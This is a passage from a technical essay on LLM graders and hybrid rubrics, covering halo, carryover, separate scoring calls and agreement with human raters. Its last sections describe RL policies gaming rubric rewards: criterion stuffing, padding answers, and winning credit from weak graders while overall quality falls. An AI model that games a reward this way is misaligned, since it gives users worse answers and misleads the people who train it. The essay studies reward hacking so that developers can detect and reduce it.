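| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On each set, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two people. Sunkavalli added this check after seeing the first result and considers the question open.

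The human raters' figures rose from at most 0.26 to at least 0.36 when 11 language models were added to the statistical model. The human ratings had not changed, so the rise probably came from changes in the predicted scores. When the statistical model included only the two people, their shared impression of an essay counted as its quality. With the language models included, the predictions mostly reflected their scores, so a person who liked an essay more than those scores implied had positive residuals on every trait. In the example above, P's residual halo would shrink if the predictions came mostly from P's ratings. Sunkavalli therefore warns that halo figures from studies with different essays, criteria or sets of raters can't be compared. A developer can still compare two prompts for the same grader if everything else stays fixed.

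### Carryover from one rating to the next

Unlike halo, carryover has a direction, because an earlier rating affects a later one. Language models are prone to carryover because each token they write depends on the text before it, including any scores.

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) provides an early demonstration. GPT-4 rated summaries of news articles for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order and in one reply. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. Part of that gap arises because the experts gave most summaries a high score for consistency, and a correlation tends to be low when one set of scores hardly varies. A shared impression could also produce a high correlation without any carryover.

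Stureborg and colleagues tested carryover more directly by changing the order in which the model rated coherence and the other qualities. When GPT-3.5 Turbo rated coherence first, Kendall's tau between its coherence scores and the experts' was 0.400. When it rated coherence second, third or fourth, tau was 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368, respectively. Agreement fell only slightly and not quite steadily, and both models are long obsolete.

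Newer models are also influenced by scores in their prompts. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a random score below the pass mark of 4, presented as an earlier attempt's score. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings in this condition. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B.

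In the models that Kapetanovic and colleagues examined more closely, it made little difference how low the earlier score was. The graders seem to have reacted more to the fact that the text had failed before than to the number itself. Neither telling the grader to disregard this information nor asking it to reason step by step reduced the drop. In a separate test on labeled business data, showing a wrong earlier label flipped about 10% of judgments that had been correct.

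Unlike these random scores, an item verdict usually contains real information about the response, so some influence on the overall score is reasonable. But the experiment suggests that an instruction such as "ignore your item scores" does little to prevent this influence if the scores remain visible.

### Interference that isn't halo

Judging criteria together can also move their scores apart. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a model's verdict on a criterion alone with its verdict when the prompt contains the whole list. In one example, Qwen3-14B graded a vague answer to a question about business ethics. It gave 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality when it judged each alone, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factuality when it judged them together with a third criterion. A measure of halo would not detect this, because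 the scores moved in opposite directions.

Such changes were common. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in both modes on 89% of criteria, but only 36% of responses had no changed verdicts. The second figure is much lower because a single changed verdict excludes a response. If each of ten verdicts independently had an 89% chance of matching, all ten would match about 31% of the time. Random variation explains little of the difference between modes, since the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when they repeated a judgment.

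Longer lists of criteria caused larger shifts in scores. On research questions scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's scores with two criteria in the prompt differed by an average of 0.20 points from the scores it gave when judging each criterion separately. With eight criteria, the average difference was 0.36 points. Changing the order of the criteria or adding irrelevant ones also altered verdicts.

A changed verdict may be better or worse than the original. The researchers used GPT-4.1's verdicts as the standard on HealthBench. Judging criteria separately gave slightly higher agreement with that standard for Qwen3-14B (80.1% against 79.5%) and Qwen3-32B (83.0% against 81.5%). Judging the list together gave higher agreement for Qwen3-8B (77.3% against 72.9%) and Llama 3.1 8B (72.6% against 70.2%). The researchers also trained the models to give the same verdicts in both modes. On the research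 questions, the share of responses with no changed verdict rose from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B. The training makes the cheaper mode, judging the list together, more consistent, but it requires access to the model's weights and treats the separate verdicts as correct.

### Separate calls compared with one call

Separate calls prevent carryover between items because each call leaves out the grader's other verdicts. They can also reduce halo. Sunkavalli rescored 125 of the Brazilian essays with six of the cheaper models, using one call per competency. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six models. Both conditions used the same essays, so true halo can't explain the drop. However, noisier ratings also correlate less, so lower halo doesn't by itself mean the scores became more accurate.

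*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared how accurate three graders were when they judged each criterion in a separate call and when they judged all of a response's criteria in one call. The graders judged about 1,000 responses on 5,003 criteria, and in both modes they gave a verdict and an explanation for every criterion. The responses came from nine datasets with human verdicts, including chemistry answers, medical conversations, dialogues and essays by English learners.

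Three graders and nine sets gave 27 comparisons. In 16 of them, accuracy in the two modes was within five points. Seven were inconclusive, and four showed a significant difference, two in favor of each mode. After correction for the number of comparisons, only two differences remained significant. Both were on the learners' essays, where judging the whole rubric at once raised accuracy by about six points for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

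Those gains probably reflect reduced severity as much as halo. Both graders scored the essays too low, and both gave higher scores when given all six traits together. Luna's average shortfall shrank from 1.28 levels to 1.05. Luna's accuracy rose from 12% to 26% on vocabulary and from 13% to 31% on syntax, but fell from 45% to 33% on cohesion. Outside the essays, no grader's overall accuracy differed significantly between modes.

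The mode did change individual verdicts, as the table shows.

| Grader | Verdicts that differed between modes | Verdicts that changed on a rerun | Cost of separate calls relative to one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | 1.82 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | 1.23 |

The rerun repeated the whole-rubric requests for about a tenth of the responses. On those same responses, changing the mode altered 4 to 10 percentage points more verdicts than rerunning did. So the mode has a real effect, but it corrected about as many verdicts as it spoiled. (The runs in the two modes were eight days apart, and an unannounced model update could account for some of the difference.)

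Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost at most 1.8 times as much. Most of the cost comes from the reasoning and explanations that graders write for every criterion, whether the criteria are graded separately or together. The extra cost grows with the length of the rubric. For Gemini, separate calls cost 1.33 times as much on medical conversations with two criteria each and 2.47 times as much on dialogues with ten.

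An earlier study found a small advantage for separate prompts. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) used 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in English as a second language, which experts had scored from 1 to 10 on nine criteria. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B scored the reviews in three ways: all nine criteria in one prompt, one criterion per turn in a continuing conversation, or nine separate prompts. Scores from separate prompts generally agreed best with the experts' scores. But each model gave similar scores in all three modes, and Wang and colleagues judged the overall effect of the prompting mode to be limited.

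Separate calls are therefore worth paying for when people will use the individual scores, for example to tell a student which skill needs work. If only the total matters, these results give little reason to expect that separate calls will make it more accurate.

### Ways to separate the overall score from the items

A hybrid rubric can score all its items in one call and still protect the overall score from their influence. The table lists the main arrangements for five items and an overall score.

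| Arrangement | Calls per response | What can still carry over |
|---|---|---|
| One reply, items first | 1 | Item verdicts to the overall score and to later items |
| One reply, overall score first | 1 | The overall score to every item, and earlier items to later ones |
| Items in one call, overall score in another | 2 | Earlier items to later ones |
| A call for each item and for the overall score | 6 | Nothing |
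| Items from one model, overall score from another | 2 | Earlier items to later ones |

Putting the overall score first takes no extra work. In *The Effect of Scoring Order on the Independence of Holistic and Analytic Scores*, Singer and LeMahieu (2011) studied human readers of student writing and concluded that readers who give both holistic and analytic scores should give the holistic score first. This order also keeps a language model's item verdicts from affecting its overall score, because the model hasn't written them yet. But every item score then follows a general verdict, which makes halo more likely.

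The order of scores in the reply may matter less for models that reason before answering. They can work through all five items in their reasoning before writing the overall score at the top of the reply. Including the checklist in the prompt can also influence the overall score.

A separate call for the overall score avoids both problems if its prompt leaves out the items and their verdicts. Weng and colleagues produce their global score this way. The grader then has to read the whole response again in a second call. In GRPO training with 16 responses per prompt, this means 32 calls instead of 16, or 96 if every item also gets its own call.

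Hiding only the verdicts is a compromise. The grader sees the five items but not how it answered them, so it can still answer a question about what the list omits. It may silently judge the items again, but a mistaken "no" from the first call won't influence it. A new turn in the same conversation doesn't hide the earlier verdicts, because they stay in the prompt.

Using a different model for the overall score also prevents carryover, but it falls well short of providing an independent second opinion, because the two models may make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a different kind of grader that returns only probabilities, and collected its most confident errors on seven of the nine sets. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors had been unrelated. Rao and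 Callison-Burch found similar patterns with the developers' more expensive models.

Two models also differ in severity. In Sunkavalli's audit, the graders' average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. An overall score from a severe model lowers every total, so fewer responses reach a fixed pass mark. Severity can change when a model is updated. The average score fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, so a developer who uses two models has to check both after every update.

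The evidence for these arrangements is uneven. The experiments on separate calls tested language models directly, but they separated items from each other, not from an overall score. The recommendation to put the overall score first rests on evidence from human readers. The case for hiding verdicts rests on evidence about scores for earlier attempts, which only resemble item verdicts.

### When the overall score should depend on the items

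Making the overall score independent of the item scores is useful when it serves as a second opinion, but it is the wrong goal when the overall score is supposed to weigh the items, as in implicit aggregation. A grader that may adjust the item sum by up to 0.15 also needs the sum and the reasons for it.

Reading the items first is also sensible when a grader is likely to overlook something important. Without a checklist, the graders in the security-report experiment by Asgari and colleagues passed most or all of the reports that had missed a planted weakness. An overall score given independently of the items would not take into account the missed weakness, which should decide the score. Similarly, a grader that has just confirmed that an answer gives an unsafe dose of sodium bicarbonate should let that affect its view of the whole answer, however well written it is. By contrast, the overall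 score for a condolence note gains little from the items, because the note is short and any attentive reader can see its main faults.

A grader can also give two overall scores, one before it sees the items and one after, much as ABGEN's human experts scored a design before and after they saw the reference. This requires a second call, and the developer can read the responses whose scores changed most. If a score fell because an item helped the grader notice a missing warning, the items worked as intended. If B's score rose from 0.4 to 0.7 only because it had met all five items, the developer should use the earlier score.

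A developer can test for carryover directly by adapting the random scores of Kapetanovic and colleagues. The developer shows the grader the same note with different sets of invented item verdicts and asks for an overall score each time. If the grader rates B at 0.7 after five invented yeses and at 0.3 after five invented noes, it is relying on the verdicts more than on the note.

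## Whether hybrid rubrics agree better with human judges

A hybrid is worth the extra calls and the work of keeping scores separate only if it predicts people's ratings of new responses better than its best single part does. Otherwise, a developer could use that part alone. Psychologists use the term "incremental validity" for the improvement that one measure adds to another.

### How much a second score can add

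Suppose people rate a large set of condolence notes. The checklist score has a correlation of 0.60 with their ratings and the holistic score has a correlation of 0.65. The gain from combining the two depends on how strongly they correlate with each other. Write r_C and r_H for their correlations with the human ratings and r_CH for the correlation between them. The best weighted combination then has a correlation R with the human ratings, where

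R² = (r_C² + r_H² − 2 r_C r_H r_CH) / (1 − r_CH²)

If r_CH is 0.70, R² is (0.36 + 0.4225 − 0.546) / 0.51, or 0.464, and R is 0.68. If r_CH is 0.95, R is 0.65. The last column of the table is for the average of the two scores after both are put on the same scale.

| Correlation between the two scores | Best combination | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
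| 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

When the checklist and holistic scores differ enough, a plain average does almost as well as the best weights. When they overlap heavily, the average does worse than the holistic score alone. The checklist stops adding anything once r_CH, the correlation between the two scores, reaches 0.60 / 0.65, or 0.92. Above that, the best formula gives the checklist a negative weight, which would mean marking notes down for meeting criteria. Halo and carryover raise r_CH, so they reduce how much adding the checklist can improve agreement with human judges.

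Fitted weights need to be tested on responses that weren't used to fit them. On the responses that were used, the best weighted combination of two scores can't agree less with human judges than the better score does alone, even if the other score is random numbers.

Detecting a small gain also requires many responses. If the scores follow a bell curve, a rise in correlation with human scores from 0.65 to 0.68 increases pairwise accuracy from about 72.5% to 73.8%. The hybrid and holistic scores would disagree on only about a tenth of pairs. With 2,000 independent pairs, a gain of this size would be statistically significant only about half the time.

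### Predicting each person's satisfaction

*LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to fit such a combination. The grader, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is long obsolete, answered nine questions about conversations between a user and an IT help assistant, each in a separate call. Eight were about particular qualities, such as naturalness, conciseness and the choice of citations. The ninth was about how satisfied the user would be overall, on a scale from 1 to 4.

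For every question, the researchers recorded the probability that the grader gave to each possible answer. A small neural network used these probabilities and a human rater's identity to predict that rater's overall satisfaction. The researchers trained it on 741 ratings that 24 professional annotators gave to 250 simulated conversations. To test it, they had 13 of the annotators hold and rate 223 real conversations with the assistants.

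| Information used | Correlation with the raters' overall satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Grader's overall answer, unadjusted | 0.143 |
| Overall question, adjusted by the network | 0.211 |
| Eight specific questions | 0.287 |
| All nine questions | 0.350 |
| All nine, without settings for individual raters | 0.198 |

The full set did better than the specific questions alone and the overall question alone, so this hybrid passes the test. (The specific questions asked for graded answers, so the result concerns an analytic rubric with an overall item, not a yes/no checklist.)

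The gain is less secure than it appears in the table. When the researchers removed only the question about whether citations were present, the correlation fell to 0.075, even though the network still had the overall question, which reached 0.211 by itself, and could have ignored the other seven. The fitting was evidently unstable, which may account for some of the difference between 0.287 and 0.350. The researchers found that difference statistically significant, but their test doesn't measure how much the results would change if they retrained the network.

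Much of the benefit also came from learning individual raters' habits. Without settings for each rater, all nine questions together did slightly worse than the adjusted overall question did with them. A developer who grades condolence notes for the general public doesn't know who will read them, so they can't make this adjustment.

Hashemi and colleagues then gave the network the raters' own answers to the eight specific questions, which alone predicted overall satisfaction with a correlation of 0.63. Adding the grader's probabilities raised it to 0.72. Better answers to the same questions would therefore have helped a great deal. But the raters' answers alone still left about 60% of the variance in satisfaction unexplained. Some of that is noise, and some is probably due to what the eight questions leave out, which a holistic item is meant to capture.

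### Weights from fewer than a hundred ratings

Most developers don't have 741 ratings. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fitted weights with fewer than 100. A language model first writes 17 graders for the task. Ten check a single criterion each, five use fuller rubrics, one uses example answers and one has an automatically tuned prompt. A search step then narrows down a pool of these graders and 48 existing measures of text quality. A regression finds the weighted mixture of the remaining measures that best follows the human ratings, and a second regression refits only the measures with the largest weights.

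The table compares this mixture with a single overall rating, which the grader, Qwen3-32B, gave using the same instructions as the human judges. The figures are Kendall's tau.

| Task | Human judgment | Overall rating | Fitted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | Rating from 1 to 100 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | Thumbs up or down | 0.272 | 0.382 |
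| Code completion | Accepted or rejected | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

The mixture was ahead on every task, though only barely on chatbot helpfulness. The human ratings seem to have helped, because another method, in which the model chose three dimensions and their weights without any human data, did worse than the overall rating on three of the five tasks.

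The large gains on product descriptions and travel plans rest on only 100 and 72 items, respectively. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the mixture for travel plans had almost no correlation with human judgments (tau of −0.034, compared with 0.199 for the overall rating). With so many candidate measures and so few ratings, a regression can easily fit chance patterns in the sample.

Ryan and colleagues' results suggest that a fitted mixture of graders usually beats one overall rating. The results don't establish whether an overall rating improves a good checklist, because the researchers did not separate the mixture's broad graders from its single-criterion ones.

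### Weights without human ratings of quality

Some methods base the weights on the grader's behavior. Shen and colleagues' method gives less weight to criteria that overlap. They tested it on 10,200 pairs of responses that people had compared on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o agreed with people on 67.1% of pairs without a rubric and on 55.2% with a rubric written from the prompt alone. With their refined criteria, agreement was 71.2% with equal weights, 72.6% with weights that a model assigned and 73.7% with the correction for overlap. The refined criteria therefore accounted for 4.1 points of the 6.6-point gain over no rubric, and the better weights accounted for the other 2.5.

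This is good evidence that a carefully built checklist can predict people's votes better than an overall judgment can. The researchers had both kinds of score for the same pairs but did not report a combined score.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, give less weight to criteria on which the grader wavers. The grader judges each criterion six times, with the instructions worded differently each time, and the majority verdict counts. The method then compares the split in the votes with about 2,000 verdicts whose correct answers are known:

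weight = (1 + number of known cases with at least as large an error) / (1 + number of known cases)

The error is the distance between the correct answer, 0 or 1, and the share of yes votes. For a new verdict, the method uses the distance from the majority verdict instead. If all six versions agree that a condolence note names the father, the distance is 0 and the criterion gets a weight of 1. If they split four to two on whether the note sounds sincere, the distance is one third. The weight is then about 0.15 if 15% of the known cases had errors at least that large. Finally, the method rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

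Pan and colleagues tested three graders on five sets of response pairs, and the new weights were more accurate than equal weights in all 15 cases. With GLM 5.3, accuracy rose by 1.5 to 5.0 points. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it rose by 2.2 points on RubricBench and by 13.4 points on the precise-instruction pairs from RewardBench 2. But the new weights helped little when the criteria were poor. When a model wrote the criteria for RubricBench, DeepSeek's accuracy was 50.1% with equal weights and 51.5% with the new ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

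Steady verdicts aren't necessarily important. Graders tend to waver on tone and helpfulness, which designers often add a holistic item to cover. Applied to a hybrid, this method could therefore give the holistic item less weight on the notes where warmth matters most. Pan and colleagues tested only checklists, so nobody has measured how often that would happen.

### When people judged the trained models

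Two projects asked people to compare responses from models before and after they were trained with a form of hybrid rubric. Weng and colleagues took 50 prompts from each of three benchmarks. For each prompt, three non-expert annotators compared the responses of a 7-billion-parameter model before and after training, without knowing which was which. By majority vote, the trained model won 76 of the 150 comparisons, tied 61 and lost 13.

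That is a clear improvement, though the annotators saw no clear difference on two fifths of the prompts. Four language models judged the same pairs and called fewer ties, with a majority vote of 95 wins, 35 ties and 20 losses. The researchers describe this as a diagnostic check. The annotators never saw responses from a policy trained on the rubric alone, so it might have done as well. Scoring the same 150 pairs with the rubric, the global score and both together would have shown which agreed best with the annotators.

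Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had much more help from experts in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained a model to write research plans. For each research goal, the grader was given a reference solution and ten criteria that another model had drawn from a published paper. A criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as having a well-justified rationale and being efficient in cost and effort. This hybrid applies broad judgments within each criterion and has no separate overall score.

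Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals. Three experts judged each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons, with a margin of 5.3 points. However, they found the trained model's plans less feasible, preferring them on feasibility in only 36.4% of comparisons. The experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan.

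Models and experts agreed much less on individual cases. The majority vote of three leading models, grading under the experts' guidelines, had a kappa of 0.297 with the experts' consensus. If two judges each preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of goals, they would agree on 58% of goals by chance, and a kappa of 0.297 would mean that they agreed on about 70%. Such grading can detect an average improvement over 100 goals, but it is unreliable for judging a single plan.

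Goel and colleagues tested the two halves of their rubric separately when training a smaller model. Plans met 29.7% of criteria with the full method, 20.9% without the goal-specific criteria and 19.8% without the general guidelines. But Claude Sonnet 4 graded those plans with the full rubric, which favors a model trained on it. The experts compared only the original model with the finished one.

### How much people agree with one another

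Disagreement among human raters limits how well any grader can agree with them. If individual raters have an average correlation of r with each other, a perfect measure of their shared view would have a correlation of √r with one rater and √(3r / (1 + 2r)) with the average of three. For r = 0.36, these limits are 0.60 and 0.79.

That value is realistic. Mukherjee and colleagues studied 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, each rated by three people. On two subjective qualities, the raters' scores correlated with one another at about 0.36, while the scores from five language models correlated with the raters' at only 0.21 and 0.24. On whether an answer met the task's checkable requirements, the correlation was 0.42 between models and raters and 0.47 among raters. The models thus came closest to people on the kind of question that suits a checklist, and the holistic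 part of a hybrid rubric is harder for them to grade as people do.

Comparing models with the average of several raters can hide this gap. On the checkable requirements, the models' correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.52 when the researchers compared them with the average of the three raters instead of with each rater. The models then appeared to do better than people, though their scores hadn't changed. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) treats a correlation of 0.301 between a model and the average of three raters as similar to the 0.298 between individual raters. Against individual raters, the model's correlation would be only about 0.22. A fair test of a hybrid compares it and each of its parts with the same human ratings.

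Adding more model scores doesn't necessarily improve agreement with human judges. Mukherjee and colleagues found that averages over several models moved toward the scores the models had in common, not toward the human scores. A hybrid that takes both its scores from the same model runs a similar risk.

### The missing comparison

The comparison most favorable to hybrids is still Weng and colleagues' test on RewardBench 2, where combining rubric and global scores clearly beat using either alone. But that benchmark uses preferred and rejected responses rather than new human ratings, and its pairs often differ in a definite way, such as a wrong fact or a broken instruction. In Gunjal and colleagues' test of graders, a model had deliberately made one answer in each pair worse. The differences between two competent condolence notes are smaller, and people may reasonably disagree about which is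 better.

Fitted weights may also fail to carry over to other people and tasks. Hashemi and colleagues tested theirs on real conversations instead of simulated ones, but with the same topic and raters. Questions about citations were among the most useful predictors of satisfaction with IT help, but they would be useless for condolence notes. Even among people judging condolence notes, bereavement counselors might weight warmth more heavily than office managers do, and a λ fitted to one group would then misrank notes for the other.

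Many data sets can't be used to test a hybrid, because people gave only one kind of score. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people and models scored students' answers on 103 criteria, and replacing one person with a model did not lower agreement on 91 of them. The overall score was the sum of the criteria, and nobody rated the answers as wholes, so a holistic item would have had no human judgment to match. The researchers advise checking model scores against human ratings for each task and criterion.

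Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, used data with human scores for both individual traits and overall quality. For one set of essays, GPT-4o agreed better with people on most traits than on overall quality. When the prompts included examples and extra context, its tau was 0.44 for overall quality and between 0.47 and 0.55 for the traits. Llama 3.1 70B agreed better on overall quality, with a tau of 0.58, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the traits. The essays' trait scores and overall scores came from separate projects with somewhat different criteria, so they are a poor basis for fitting a hybrid.

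Their other data set, InfoBench, suits the purpose better. It has 250 responses to 50 instructions, and three experts gave each response both an overall rating and yes/no answers to a checklist. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues also collected both kinds of score from two models, but they compared the formats without combining them. A researcher could fit weights for a model's two scores on some of the instructions and test them on the rest without collecting new ratings, but could detect only a fairly large gain with a sample this size. Because the same experts gave both kinds of score, their checklist answers may have influenced their overall ratings and made the checklist look better than it is.

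## How training exploits a pure checklist

A checklist can match human judgments of existing responses well and still work badly as a training reward, because training shifts the policy's responses toward whatever raises the score most easily. With a pure checklist, this can lead to criterion stuffing, in which the policy adds material to satisfy the listed criteria and makes the response worse as a whole.

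### A fixed price for every criterion

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* explains the incentive with a short formula. Let pᵢ be the probability that the policy's response meets criterion i. Then

expected reward = Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Raising pᵢ by 0.1 adds a tenth of that criterion's share of the total weight to the reward, however hard the improvement was. The policy can therefore raise its reward fastest by improving on the easy criteria. In a medical answer, correctly judging how urgent a case is may add no more to the reward than including a reminder to drink water.

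Suppose the condolence checklist has twenty items of equal weight. One asks for a particular memory of the father, while many of the others need only a stock sentence, such as a greeting to the family. Note C contains the memory and meets eleven other items, so it scores 0.60. Note D meets the same eleven and leaves out the memory, but adds four stock sentences that each meet another item, so it scores 0.75. Giving the memory a weight of 5 would put C ahead, but D would still beat it with six added stock sentences instead of four. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also objects that weighted sums let good performance on additional criteria offset failure on essential ones.

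GRPO weakens the hard item further because it compares each note only with others in its group. If 5% of the policy's notes contain a good memory, 44% of groups of 16 notes contain none, and in those groups the policy learns only from the other items.

The policy's input also doesn't include the rubric, so any sentence it writes has only some chance of meeting an item. A sentence with a one-in-ten chance of meeting an item worth 0.05 adds 0.005 to the expected reward. If no item penalizes length, nothing offsets that gain, so the policy can raise its expected reward by including anything that a rubric writer might have wanted.

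Before any training, the researchers tested the incentive by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a concrete item without analyzing it raised the item-sum reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Adding an unwarranted, high-risk test made almost no difference (+0.3). An answer that dropped its key advice and named one more item would therefore score roughly 6 points higher. These results show which changes the reward favors, but not how far training will push a policy toward them.

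### Separating grader errors from gaps in the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what policies learn from rubric-based rewards. They took medical and science questions from four public datasets, with rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection of model-written criteria. They used 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts for training and separate prompts for testing. They trained their main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO.

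In each field, they trained the policy once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models that played no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the responses. This let the researchers separate two kinds of failure. If the training grader marks a criterion as met and the panel, using the same rubric, disagrees, the grader is probably at fault. If the panel approves a response when using the rubric but rates it poorly without the rubric, the rubric is probably at fault.

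*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking as the gap between the training grader's scores and a stronger grader's scores. This measure detects the first failure but can miss the second, because both graders use the same incomplete rubric.

### Credit for criteria that were not met

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly credited. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected.

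| Training grader | Agreement with panel, medical | Agreement with panel, science | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The problem also occurred with larger policies. With the weak medical grader, the rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

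The 65% rate covers only new credits, so it doesn't mean that 65% of the policy's score was false. The 7-billion-parameter policy improved under the weak medical grader. Its score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. As real gains run out, errors make up a larger share of new credits even if the number of errors stays the same. But HealthBench results suggest that the policy also got worse late in training. Its score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. Under the strong grader, the score reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

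The rates for the strong grader are harder to interpret because its macro F1 against labels from medical and science experts was about 80, almost the same as the panel members' scores. When the panel disagreed with it, the panel may sometimes have been wrong. The weak grader scored 76.3 on medicine and 74.5 on science, so there is better reason to trust the panel over the weak grader.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. It found three main types, which might look like this in a condolence note:

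- Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%). The criterion requires an offer of help and a day for it, and the grader accepts "I can bring dinner."
- Treating something implied as if the response had stated it (34.6%). The note says "take all the time you need," and the grader decides that it says no reply is necessary.
- Imprecise matching (29.4%). The criterion requires a particular memory of the father, and the grader accepts "he was a wonderful man."

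The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The proportions also hardly changed during training. Splitting compound criteria would prevent many errors of the first type. Preventing the other two types requires a more careful grader or more exact wording.

A developer who can't afford a panel may still be able to tell when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write ten responses, and measured how much the probability it assigned to those responses fell when the rubric was removed. A smaller drop means that the policy writes more like it would with the rubric, even when the rubric isn't there. Over each run, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. The training grader's score kept rising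 until the end or almost the end, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop.

In the same test, the untrained 7-billion-parameter policy scored 0.75 with the panel when its prompt included the medical rubric. That is about twice the best score it reached under the weak grader without seeing the rubric. The policy could meet most of the criteria when they were in its prompt, so much of its difficulty came from not having them. When a policy can't see the criteria, covering everything is rewarded.

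### When the grader is right and the rubric is incomplete

For the second failure, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the policy trained under the strong medical grader on 500 prompts, with the panel judging each pair of responses in both orders. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original model's response on 78.4%. There was a clear majority both with and without the rubric on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the panel preferred the trained model with the rubric but the original model without it.

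The panel's ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show where the trained model lost ground.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

(The change in relevance reflects rounding.) Average response length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. A stronger training grader reduced the loss of overall quality but didn't prevent it. In a comparison of all four main runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points under the weak grader and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points.

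The preference for the original model may be somewhat exaggerated. Graders "without the rubric" still had detailed instructions, which told them to pay special attention to false claims and to score a response that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. They also rated conciseness and relevance before giving the overall score, and those earlier ratings could have lowered it. No people compared these responses, so it is unknown whether patients or doctors would share the panel's preference.

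The policy may have been exploiting gaps in the rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such gaps with a question about the capital of France. A response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks because the rubric checks only the name. Similarly, a condolence note could earn full marks for including a specific memory of the father, even if the policy invented it.

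Yang and colleagues look for such gaps before training. One model writes bad responses that satisfy the whole rubric, and another revises the rubric to catch them. These revisions raised average accuracy on nine sets of response pairs from 70.1% to 77.1%. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so closing gaps doesn't necessarily require a much longer list.

### Presence-based and absence-based criteria

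Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the rubrics rewarded adding material far more than they penalized bad material. Presence-based criteria reward a response for containing something, while absence-based criteria reward it for avoiding something, such as an invented fact. All five items on the original condolence checklist are presence-based. "Does not mention work deadlines" would be absence-based, and so is the part of the universal requirement that forbids off-topic material.

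A model classified 12,956 medical criteria as presence-based or absence-based. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. The table shows how often responses met each kind before and after training with the strong grader.

| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Before | After |
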